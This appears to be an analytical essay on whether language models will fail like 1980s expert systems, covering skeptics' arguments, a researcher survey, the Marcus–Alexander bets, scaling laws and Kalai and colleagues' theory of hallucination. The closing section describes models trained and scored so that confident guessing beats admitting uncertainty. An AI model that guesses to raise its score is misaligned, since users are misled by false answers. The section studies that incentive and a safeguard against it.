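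But the history of "it only needs scaling up" includes at least one success. Mitchell recalls that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on simple examples but could not cope with complex problems. With huge datasets, faster chips and better training methods, the same family of techniques later solved many problems that had defeated AI. Anyone who said in 1990 that neural networks mainly needed more data and computing power was largely right, although the improvements in training also mattered. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* similarly contrasts most earlier AI techniques, which impressed people on toy problems but collapsed on practical ones, with the neural networks of the 2010s, which exceeded expectations in one application after another. The habit of mind Hill describes may be a bad reason for confidence, but it sometimes produces correct forecasts.

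### From the same failure to the same fate

Few skeptics make the whole argument that language models fail in the same way as expert systems and will therefore meet the same fate. The version below combines points that different skeptics have made.

1. Expert systems failed at or just beyond the edge of their scope, usually without warning. McCarthy supplied this premise, and Mitchell and Brachman and Levesque repeat the point about failure at the edge.
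2. They failed because they lacked common sense. This also goes back to McCarthy, and Mitchell, Brachman and Levesque all endorse it.
3. More rules and more hand-written facts widened their scope without giving them common sense, so they never became general. Brachman and Levesque supply this, with Cyc as a leading example.
4. Language models fail in the same way. Mitchell supplies this for deep learning as a whole.
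5. Language models fail for the same reason. Brachman and Levesque claim this for systems trained on large amounts of data, and Lenat and Marcus make a related claim about language models.
6. More data, computation and training will widen the scope of language models without giving them common sense. Hill hints at this but does not assert it, and writers who rely on the comparison usually leave it unstated.
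7. Therefore present methods will not turn language models into general intelligence.

Two systems can fail in the same way for different reasons, though writers often assume the reason is the same. A car that will not start may have a flat battery or an empty tank, and fixing one does not fix the other. Mitchell explains the two kinds of brittleness separately, which shows that the claim of a shared cause needs its own evidence.

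The argument depends even more on its unstated premise about training. Adding a rule to XCON gave it only that rule, so it is easy to see why a thousand more rules did not give it common sense. Training a network on more text is different because nobody decides which facts go in, and the network can pick up regularities that no sentence states. It might learn that the dead stay dead from the way millions of sentences refer to dead people, whereas the Cyc team expected to type that fact in. The history of XCON cannot show whether a network learns enough in this way, or whether it then uses what it has learned.

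Hill's comparison concerns what people believed rather than how systems work, so it does not belong in the chain. It should instead be used as a reason to give less weight to a developer's confidence. If experts in the 1980s were equally sure and were wrong, then confidence is poor evidence today.

If language models are to meet "the same fate" as expert systems, that can only mean falling short of generality, because their commercial histories already differ. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes the AI of the last century as rarely used outside the laboratory and that of this century as widely used on the platforms of large technology companies. A skeptic can accept this and still argue that language models will never be general.

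### What each claim predicts

Marcus is unusual among these authors in saying explicitly how errors change as models grow. In 2022 he wrote in Nautilus that models larger than GPT-3 were starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and he cited a Google paper which, in his summary, found that making such models bigger made them more fluent but no more trustworthy. He also rejected word prediction as a measure of comprehension. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had used that measure in 2020 when they found that networks performed better the more data they received. Readers have to infer the other authors' predictions from what they say about causes.

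| Claim | Expected as models grow | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same symptom (Mitchell) | No fixed trend. Scores on altered problems trail scores on the originals for as long as shortcuts pay off in training. | Models do equally well on both, and give warning when they are likely to be wrong. |
| Same cause, common sense as an ability (Brachman and Levesque) | Errors become rare on familiar cases and remain common on unfamiliar ones. | Errors fall about as fast on new kinds of case as on familiar ones. |
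| Same cause, missing knowledge and reasoning (Lenat and Marcus) | Fluency improves much more than truthfulness until developers add explicit knowledge and a separate reasoner. | A network without these additions becomes dependable. |
| Same habit (Hill) | Nothing about error rates. Developers need more and more special additions. | General methods keep reducing errors with few special additions. |

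A falling average error rate is therefore weaker evidence against the skeptics than it seems. XCON's average error rate also fell as the system grew. The improvement counts against Brachman and Levesque only if it appears on cases unlike those in the training data. Such cases are hard to find because the training text is so large and developers seldom publish it.

Lenat and Marcus's prediction has a different problem, in that it is hard to test. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, notes that developers already connect language models to calculators, databases and formal reasoning systems. If a model with such tools stops making a certain kind of error, Lenat and Marcus could fairly claim the result as a success for the hybrid they recommended, and a proponent of scaling could fairly claim it as ordinary progress in the current programme.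 The result would refute only the claim that no system built around a language model can become reliable, which Lenat and Marcus never made.

### How many researchers share the doubt

For the same report, AAAI surveyed its community of AI researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

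The survey drew 475 respondents, about 20 percent of them students. North America accounted for 53 percent, Asia for 20 percent and Europe for 19 percent. A university was the main affiliation for 67 percent and a corporate research laboratory for 19 percent. Staff at the laboratories that build the largest models therefore probably make up a small part of the sample. They know the newest systems best but also have the most to gain from optimism, so their small share could make the results either less or more reliable.

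Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent, about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the 76 percent as a share of all 475 respondents, but if the AGI topic worked like the others, it was a share of a smaller group. AAAI warns about self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI.

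Live Science also changed the question. Its article says the researchers were judging the scaling of large language models, but the survey's wording covers every current approach. "Dead end" also goes well beyond what the respondents said. A respondent could believe that scaling alone is unlikely to produce AGI and still expect it to come from neural networks plus one or two new ideas, or regard language models as a necessary part of the eventual system.

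Asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, 61.8 percent of respondents said at least half, including 24.8 percent who said three quarters or more. The remaining 38.2 percent said a quarter or less. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84 percent thought neural networks alone would be insufficient for AGI. The majority thus wanted to bring back much of the explicit logic that expert systems ran on, which suggests that they did not see that logic as the main flaw of the 1980s systems. Around 60 percent disagreed that researchers would soon solve factuality (keeping a system from stating falsehoods) or the broader problem of trustworthiness.

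These figures support the skeptics' conclusion more than their comparison with expert systems. The scaling question did not mention expert systems, and people could answer "unlikely" for many reasons. According to The Decoder's summary, the report gives several, including weak long-term planning, the inability to keep learning after training and the lack of a structured memory for past events. XCON could not learn from its own corrected orders either, but poor long-term planning has little to do with the cholera patient or the rusty Chevrolet. The survey also reflects views from when reasoning models were new, as the panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025.

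### Whether the skeptics have moved

Mitchell's position became more specific after 2021. At a scientific meeting after ChatGPT's release, she said that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". According to Science News, she judged that language models did not yet understand the world in a human sense by that standard. She did not deny that AI might one day reach a similar level, perhaps with a different kind of understanding. The standard is useful because it describes testable behaviour, so she would have a clear reason to change her mind if models passed.

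Marcus argued for hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation in his 2022 Nautilus article. He kept to that remedy in his 2023 paper with Lenat, which describes what such a hybrid might look like.

The economist Gary Smith took a harder line in Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*. He argued that language models do not know how words relate to the real world and that scaling up "won't solve this fundamental weakness". He presents this as the same objection he had made to data mining in four earlier books. A program that searches data for patterns would work identically if someone replaced the labels with random characters. Lenat and colleagues had made almost the same criticism of medical rules in 1985, when they rewrote one with the label F083.

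Smith supports his view by arguing that useful relationships are limited, while coincidental patterns multiply as the data grow, so any pattern a program finds becomes less likely to be useful. In one of his examples, researchers devised a rule for trading shares based on how often people searched Google for the word "debt". Over the seven years they studied, the rule returned 23.0 percent a year, against 2.2 percent for simply holding the shares. Over the next seven years, it returned 2.81 percent, against 8.60 percent.

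This is a good example of a shortcut, but it fits language models less well. If coincidences swamped real patterns as the data grew, larger networks should get worse at predicting text they had not seen, but in Kaplan's results they got better. Smith also thinks that corrections from human experts help only with the prompts those experts foresee. He allows for less reduction in errors than Mitchell or Marcus does, so his position is the easiest of the three to test.

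## The proponents' case: errors that shrink and have other causes

Critics have repeatedly published lists of absurd mistakes by language models, and later models have got most of the items right. This track record is the best-known reply to the skeptics. Proponents also argue that a network that has not finished learning errs for a different reason than a program with a missing rule. Some add that people make absurd mistakes too. The track record is the easiest of these arguments to check, because Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander debated it in public and Alexander bet on it.

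### Two lists of blunders

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of prompts that had defeated GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. Each prompt was the beginning of a passage for the model to continue. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each, and it continued a passage about a speaker who grew up in Hamburg by making the speaker fluent in English. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a lavishly funded test of whether a network can learn to reason from data alone, with nothing built in, and concluded that the idea had so far failed.

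GPT-3 followed within months, with much the same design and about 100 times as many parameters. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a second list in MIT Technology Review. When given a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was now dead. In another story, it had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis said that they had designed the prompts to be hard and had discarded those that a game built on GPT-3 handled sensibly. Their list showed that GPT-3 could fail in these ways, but not how often it did.

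In June 2022, Alexander, a psychiatrist, tried prompts from both lists on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the scores in *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, he judged that the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly they were graded. On six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it scored four and a half. It got the half point for the lawyer prompt, where it still put the lawyer in the bathing suit but added that this was not normally appropriate in court. Alexander also tried a similar prompt alongside each original to check whether OpenAI had entered answers to Marcus's questions by hand, and found no sign that it had.

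Alexander thought the prompts' wording caused some of the remaining errors. One prompt described a speaker who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and left the model to fill in which language the speaker spoke fluently. The model supplied Spanish. Marcus wanted English, but Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a reasonable way to continue the sentence. When Alexander reworded the prompt to be about the person's first language, the model gave English.

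Alexander wrote that every deficiency Marcus pointed out went away within a year or two, in the next model. That is a slight exaggeration, since by his own scoring two to four of the nine GPT-2 prompts still failed after more than two years. But his main point still holds. If a later model of the same general kind stops making a mistake, the mistake was not evidence of a limit on that kind of model.

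### What the retests could not show

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but denied that the underlying problem, the lack of a model of the world, had gone away. In his view the newer systems had simply seen more examples of how people use words, and he and Davis could still break them easily.

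He also suggested that his published prompts might have entered the training data, which the companies keep secret. Alexander's similar prompts make it unlikely that OpenAI had hand-coded a reply about trophies, but they would not show whether a company had trained its model on many problems of the same type.

Davis found a more important flaw in the method. Alexander had retested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that had got worse. Because language models choose their words partly by chance, retesting only failures can also make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts correctly half the time, and a critic runs it once and publishes the roughly 50 failures. Anyone who reruns those prompts on the same model will get correct answers to about 25 of them. When Davis reran the full set from the Technology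 Review article, he found fewer outright wacky answers and some corrections, but some answers had got worse, and the overall gain was much smaller than Alexander's six prompts had suggested.

Davis also reported a new failure. Researchers had just discovered that GPT-3 did better on some tests if the prompt ended with an instruction to think step by step. On his first attempt, Davis wrote that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when the cow would be alive again, and added the instruction. GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born. The answer missed that dead animals stay dead, which is almost exactly the fact that the Cyc team had expected to type in by hand.

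Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed. By this point the two men agreed about most of the facts, including that later models would correct most of the failures on any published list and that a determined critic could compile another.

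They disagreed about what to infer. Alexander imagined an ideal test containing every reasoning problem a person might be given. If GPT-2 gets 20 percent of it right and GPT-3 gets 40 percent, he saw no reason why a later GPT could not reach 100 percent, and he complained that Marcus could not name a kind of problem that would stay out of reach. Marcus then named one in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*. He said he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and say when to laugh.

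The trend counts against the skeptics only if it holds for unpublished problems, chosen before anyone sees how the old or the new model does on them. Critics should also have more trouble finding failures. Alexander later made a forecast of roughly this sort. He gave a 30 percent chance that Marcus would still be able to find three fairly normal situations in which the best models, more than half the time, make ridiculous errors that a human teenager would avoid.

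### The bet on five pictures

The argument had started over DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Alexander had tried to use it to design stained glass and found that it mixed up which object belonged with which. He guessed that a few months of research would fix this. Marcus had been arguing that such systems would not master what he called compositionality, the ability to combine parts according to their stated relations, and that there could be no AGI without it. One of Alexander's readers, Vitor, thought that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI, and offered to bet.

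*Gary Marcus*, an archive page that collects passages from Alexander's blog, preserves the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image generator that either of them could get at, with Alexander choosing which. Each prompt named a style and a scene:

- stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven that holds a key in its beak
- oil painting: a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
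- digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell tied to its tail
- 3D render: an astronaut in space who is holding a fox with lipstick on
- pixel art: a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

The generator would make ten images for each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. DALL-E 2 failed on all five. The terms required little consistency, since Alexander could win with 3 correct images out of 50.

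In September 2022, Alexander announced that he had won the bet in three months. A Google employee had run the prompts through Imagen, a model the public could not use, and sent back ten images for each. Marcus objected, and Alexander granted him some sensible points about how sure anyone should be after five examples, but still thought the pictures were some evidence that scaling and ordinary progress improve compositionality.

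As Alexander (2025) recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, an independent evaluation then found that the Imagen pictures did not meet the bet's terms. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also fell short in January 2024. Imagen 3 may have passed late that year, but nobody confirmed it. Alexander won the bet in June 2025 with pictures from ChatGPT 4o's image generator.

Vitor's prediction failed, because a picture generator passed the test without being close to a general intelligence. Alexander's did better, but he had expected a fix within months and guessed that it would come from DALL-E 3, which he imagined as much bigger than DALL-E 2 and otherwise basically the same. DALL-E 3 was one of the systems that failed. Alexander's claim of victory in 2022 also shows how easily someone who expects progress can accept a picture that a neutral judge would reject.

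Marcus's worry about published prompts applies more strongly here, because these five had been on a popular blog for three years. He responded to the settlement by saying that well-known examples are a poor test of broad abilities. He also said his main claim in 2022 had been that pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucination and reasoning, and he thought that claim still held. One reader tried lightly altered versions of Marcus's old image prompts on the ChatGPT generator. It drew a horse riding a cowboy without trouble, but made many errors in a scene with a woman writing with her left hand and a watch showing 3:20. Although this was a single informal trial, it suggests that the generator had learned more than five famous pictures.

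### Scale or further training

Alexander titled his first post "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", but his retests provide little evidence about size. Davis identified the newer version of GPT-3 as InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 with additional training on human instructions and ratings. OpenAI's published InstructGPT models were no larger than GPT-3, so any improvement Alexander saw on the second list probably came from post-training. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is much better evidence that size reduces errors. Marcus himself described GPT-3 as essentially a bigger GPT-2, and as genuinely better.

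Comparing GPT-4o with DALL-E 2 does not isolate the effect of parameter count either, because GPT-4o handles text and images in one model, whereas DALL-E 2 was a separate image generator.

The two men did try to pin the difference down in 2022. Alexander put probabilities on five statements, and Marcus answered them.

| Statement | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Basically agrees |
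| Before 2030, one will make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Too vague, since "deep-learning-based" could include hybrids |
| The first AGI will be an important descendant of the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" could also cover a half-symbolic hybrid |
| The same, without people deliberately adding symbolic systems of the sort Marcus favours | 66% | 20% |
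| The same, without any further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum for handling more than short texts | 40% | 10% |

Even Alexander thought it more likely than not that AGI would need a new paradigm. Marcus supported his lower figures with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Some of the abilities it tested improved as models grew, but the BIG-bench paper concluded that improving the others would need new approaches as well as scale.

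By the end of 2024, the industry was debating the distinction. Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, summarised an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on whether making models bigger had stopped working. No large laboratory had made a convincing leap since GPT-4, and attention had shifted to using more computation on each question, as reasoning models do. A LessWrong post from February 2025, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, argues that reasoning models do much better on the kinds of task Marcus was citing because they can double-check their work, but are still language models, with a lot of extra reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results).

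Either side could read this as a victory. Marcus said that scale alone would not be enough, and developers did turn to something else. But they turned to more training and longer computation, while he had expected them to need a component that stores and manipulates explicit symbols. His promise about GPT-10 covers only a model without "extra bells and whistles", so a reasoning model that understood films would not strictly oblige him to make the video.

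The skeptics' argument depends on the premise that no amount of data, computation and training will give language models common sense. If reinforcement learning removes errors across many kinds of problem, that counts against the premise as much as removing them by making models larger. But if people had to create separate examples for each class of error, improving a language model would start to resemble maintaining the expert system XCON.

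### An error in unfinished learning

XCON often failed because a rule was missing, and a person then had to write it. Proponents think a language model usually fails because it has not yet learned enough from text that already contains what it needs. If so, the remedy is more learning, and nobody has to know which fact was missing.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave an unusually full version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He pictures a large network as a huge number of small candidate solutions that compete to predict the text. Training first finds those that memorise fragments or rely on superficial cues, because they are the simplest. He sums this up as "neural nets are lazy". If the network or the data are too small, training gets no further, and the resulting system is full of shortcuts.

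With more data, the shortcuts lose their advantage. Gwern gives the example of addition. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of adding would need, so at first storing them takes less space. But it cannot store every sum on the internet. As examples accumulate, the stored answers outgrow the method, and adding eventually becomes the most compact way to predict the next digit. He cites similar behaviour in programs that learn video games. When trained on hundreds of levels, they learn each level separately and get worse at others, but when trained on thousands they begin to cope with levels they have never seen.

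Gwern agrees with Mitchell that networks learn shortcuts, but he regards these as an early stage of learning and expects larger models to stop relying on them.

Gwern extends the argument from arithmetic to common sense. A model first learns easy regularities, such as which letters are frequent, and then spelling, grammar and which words go together. What remains is difficult. Predicting a story well requires keeping track of who is dead, and predicting what happens to ice cream in a freezer requires knowing that it stays frozen. People's writing constantly relies on such facts, even if they never state them. He therefore thinks that a network that could predict text as well as a person does would have to understand what a person understands.

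One difficulty is that these mistakes add very little to a model's measured prediction error. Developers measure prediction in bits per character, where a lower number is better. Random guessing needs 8 bits, and people manage about 0.7. Gwern calculates that a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" does less than 0.02 bits worse than one that always gets the pronoun right. Describing a character as alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later adds far less than that. Gwern concludes that the last fractions of a bit are the ones that require intelligence to remove. One could equally conclude that training puts very little pressure on a network to fix the errors that people find most absurd.

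The improvement from scale is also regular but slow. Gwern uses a formula from OpenAI's work on GPT-3:

L = 2.57 × C<sup>−0.048</sup>

Here C is the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second), and L is the loss, or how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would lower the loss to 1.24, a fall of about 28 percent. Halving GPT-3's loss would take nearly two million times as much. Gwern writes that he does not know what new abilities the lower loss would bring, and that as far as he knows nobody else does either.

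He also lists reasons why the argument might fail in practice. Logical reasoning might leave so faint a trace in text that all the text in existence would not be enough to learn it from, or networks might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning anything deeper. The second possibility is close to the prediction in *larger language models may disappoint you* that bigger models would more readily produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning but remain weak at it compared with their other abilities. Marcus also cautioned that the scaling laws are only observations and could stop holding, much as Moore's law about computer chips arguably began to slow after decades.

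Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods of search and learning that could exploit more computing power had repeatedly beaten attempts to build in human knowledge of the task. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, an online response to Mitchell, uses this history against her suggestion that AI may need a better understanding of human cognition. On Sutton's reading, expert systems lost out because people supplied their knowledge by hand.

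But Sutton has doubts about language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He argued that they learn to imitate what people write rather than learning from the consequences of their own actions, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He was not asking for a return to rules or for Marcus's hybrids. Someone can therefore fully accept the bitter lesson and still think that language models are the wrong place to apply it.

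Proponents have good reason to say that the two kinds of system acquire knowledge differently, but this doesn't show that a language model's errors are curable. Showing that would require evidence that networks replace shortcuts with general methods in everyday reasoning, as well as in arithmetic and video games, and that the available text is enough for them to do so. The argument also applies only to errors that a general pattern could correct. It doesn't cover errors about facts such as a particular man's birthday, which can't be inferred from patterns in text that doesn't state it.

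### People make mistakes too

Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent to GPT-3's 63. He argued that nobody would say the child lacked some special faculty for modelling the world, since she has the same brain parts as an adult and merely uses them less well. He suspected that enough pattern-matching turns into world-modelling, in brains and perhaps in networks, though he put his confidence in this at close to 50-50. He also recalled a dream at least as strange as the lawyer in the bathing suit, in which his bride failed to appear at their wedding and he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests.

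His other evidence comes from the psychologist A. R. Luria, who gave reasoning problems to Uzbek peasants in the Soviet Union. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander infers that people develop formal logic from less orderly thinking, through schooling and effort, rather than being born with it.

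One child and a handful of prompts can't establish a rate, and the peasant's example doesn't support the proponents' case well. He failed to draw the inference, but he also refused to assert something he had no grounds for. DeepSeek-V3 had no grounds for the three different birthdays it gave for Kalai, but it asserted them anyway. By McCarthy's second mark of brittleness, which concerns recognizing one's own limits, the peasant did better than the language model.

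Marcus rejected the comparison because he thinks a worthwhile AGI should do better than people where people are especially weak. Humans are bad at arithmetic, he argued, but nobody could claim to have built a general intelligence by showing that a machine makes arithmetic errors.

Marcus's objection concerns how good a machine ought to be, whereas Alexander was answering an argument about what errors prove. Alexander is right on that narrower point. If absurd mistakes ruled out general intelligence, they would rule it out in dreamers and small children, so a skeptic has to say which mistakes matter and why. But a human-like error rate does little to prove that a machine has general intelligence. MYCIN did as well as Stanford's specialists on meningitis without any understanding that a patient could die. To go further, proponents would have to show that language models make the same sorts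 of mistakes as people in similar circumstances, and catch and correct them about as well.

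## Why language models make things up, and whether expert systems failed for the same reason

A language model asked for an obscure person's birthday may give a date it cannot infer from its training text instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025, and a revised version appeared in Nature as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining leads a model to produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI, which would benefit if hallucination could be fixed, but readers can check the mathematics. Whether expert systems failed for the same reason depends on how much of this explanation also applies to a program such as MYCIN.

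### Judging text and producing it

The proof starts from a simpler task, in which a program sees a statement and has to label it valid or invalid. Developers don't set a language model this task in pretraining, but its probabilities can do the job. If the model gives a statement a high enough probability, label it valid, and otherwise label it invalid. A model that writes almost nothing but valid text should produce mostly correct labels. So if the labels are bad, the model must also write a good deal of invalid text. The theorem puts a number on this:

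err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- **V** and **E** are the valid and the erroneous texts among all plausible ones, and |V| and |E| are how many there are of each.
- **err<sub>iiv</sub>** is the share of wrong labels on the is-it-valid task. Half of the test statements follow the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. The cut-off for the label "valid" is a probability above 1/|E|.
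- **δ** measures miscalibration at that cut-off. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and the share those texts really have in the language it is learning.

One of the two possible labeling errors is marking a false statement "valid", which happens when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents each false statement with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model writes the mislabeled statement more than twice as often as the test presents it, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

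In the other case, a true statement gets the label "invalid" because its probability is too low. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the real language does. True statements below the cut-off account for little of it, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest must be on false statements. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

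Suppose people occasionally mention a woman's birthday, but never in the text a model trained on, and the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. All the dates therefore get the label "invalid", which is wrong only for the true one. Since the true date makes up half the test, err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 0.997.

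### Birthdays that appear once

Developers cannot list the facts that their training text leaves out, but they can estimate how many there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, that suggests there are many she hasn't seen yet. If 20 of her 100 sightings are of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20 percent.

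Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should be wrong on at least 20 percent of birthdays. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their number helps estimate how many others never appear.

The exact theorem subtracts some small corrections from the 20 percent. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the error rate is at least

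sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of 99 percent or more, where sr is the share of examples that occur once. For a hundred million examples and a δ of zero, the corrections come to about two percentage points, so the guaranteed error rate is 18 percent. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that does almost exactly this badly and no worse, so nobody could prove a much higher figure from the same assumptions.

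The bound is close to zero for the capitals of countries, which appear again and again, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues add that an experimental study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

### What the proof assumes, and how abstention escapes it

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which would only add to the model's own, so this assumption makes the result stronger. The version with prompts assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and expect a mismatch to raise the error rate. The 20 percent result also requires each fact to have only one wording and to be arbitrary, so that nothing else in the text hints at the answer.

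There must also be many more wrong answers than right ones. On a true-or-false question, the ratio of valid to erroneous answers, |V|/|E|, is 1, which reduces the bound to about zero, so multiple-choice questions need a separate theorem. *Innovation* (2026) explains that under an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia was hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that wasn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer proof only requires that texts be divided into valid and erroneous ones.

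The argument depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the texts above the cut-off too much total probability, lowering all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training pushes the model toward such improvements.

A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so the lower bound on its error rate can't be above zero. In the birthday example, that reply counts as valid, which makes |V| 2. The model gives the reply a probability of 1, whereas people who write about the woman's birthday give the date. The model therefore avoids hallucination by predicting text very badly, and δ is 1. The bound becomes 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 1, which is below zero and so rules out no error rate.

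Pretraining does not allow that, but post-training does, because developers then train for goals besides prediction. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that anyone could combine a calculator with a database of questions and answers to build a system that never hallucinates, as long as it says "I don't know" to everything else.

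Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not do the same. A well-calibrated model would learn to give that reply about as often as the text's writers did, which depends on what they knew and has little to do with which facts the model lacks.

Language models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. They became notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Other errors arise because a model cannot represent a distinction that the task requires. A trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. After the words "out of", its prediction cannot depend on whether the sentence began with "he" or "she". If half the sentences begin with each,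 it will get "his mind" or "her mind" wrong at least half the time.

The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK have a related cause. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so individual letters are hard to count. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counts them reliably by first spelling the word out. They also attribute some errors to falsehoods copied from the training text, and to questions too different from those seen in training.

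### Why the fault survives further training

Post-training reduces hallucination substantially, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess at a date has a 10 percent chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score however small the chance, so a developer who picks the version with the best score will tend to pick one that guesses.

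School examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error, where t is a chosen threshold. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error loses 3 points and the 10 percent guess scores an average of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6, so abstaining is clearly better. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in each question, because otherwise a model cannot adjust its caution to the stakes.

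"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer that includes hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. Letting models search the web does not change the incentive, since a guess still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

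For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The net score in the table adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and counts an abstention as zero.

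| Model | Correct answers, without and with the safeguard | Net score, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 0.07, 0.14 |

A developer who looks only at the share of correct answers would reject the safeguard for all four models, although it makes each less likely to mislead a user. When the questions stated the scoring rule, models with the safeguard did better under every rule, including the one without a penalty. Under that rule, the instructions were to guess, and the second step picked the better of the model's two answers.

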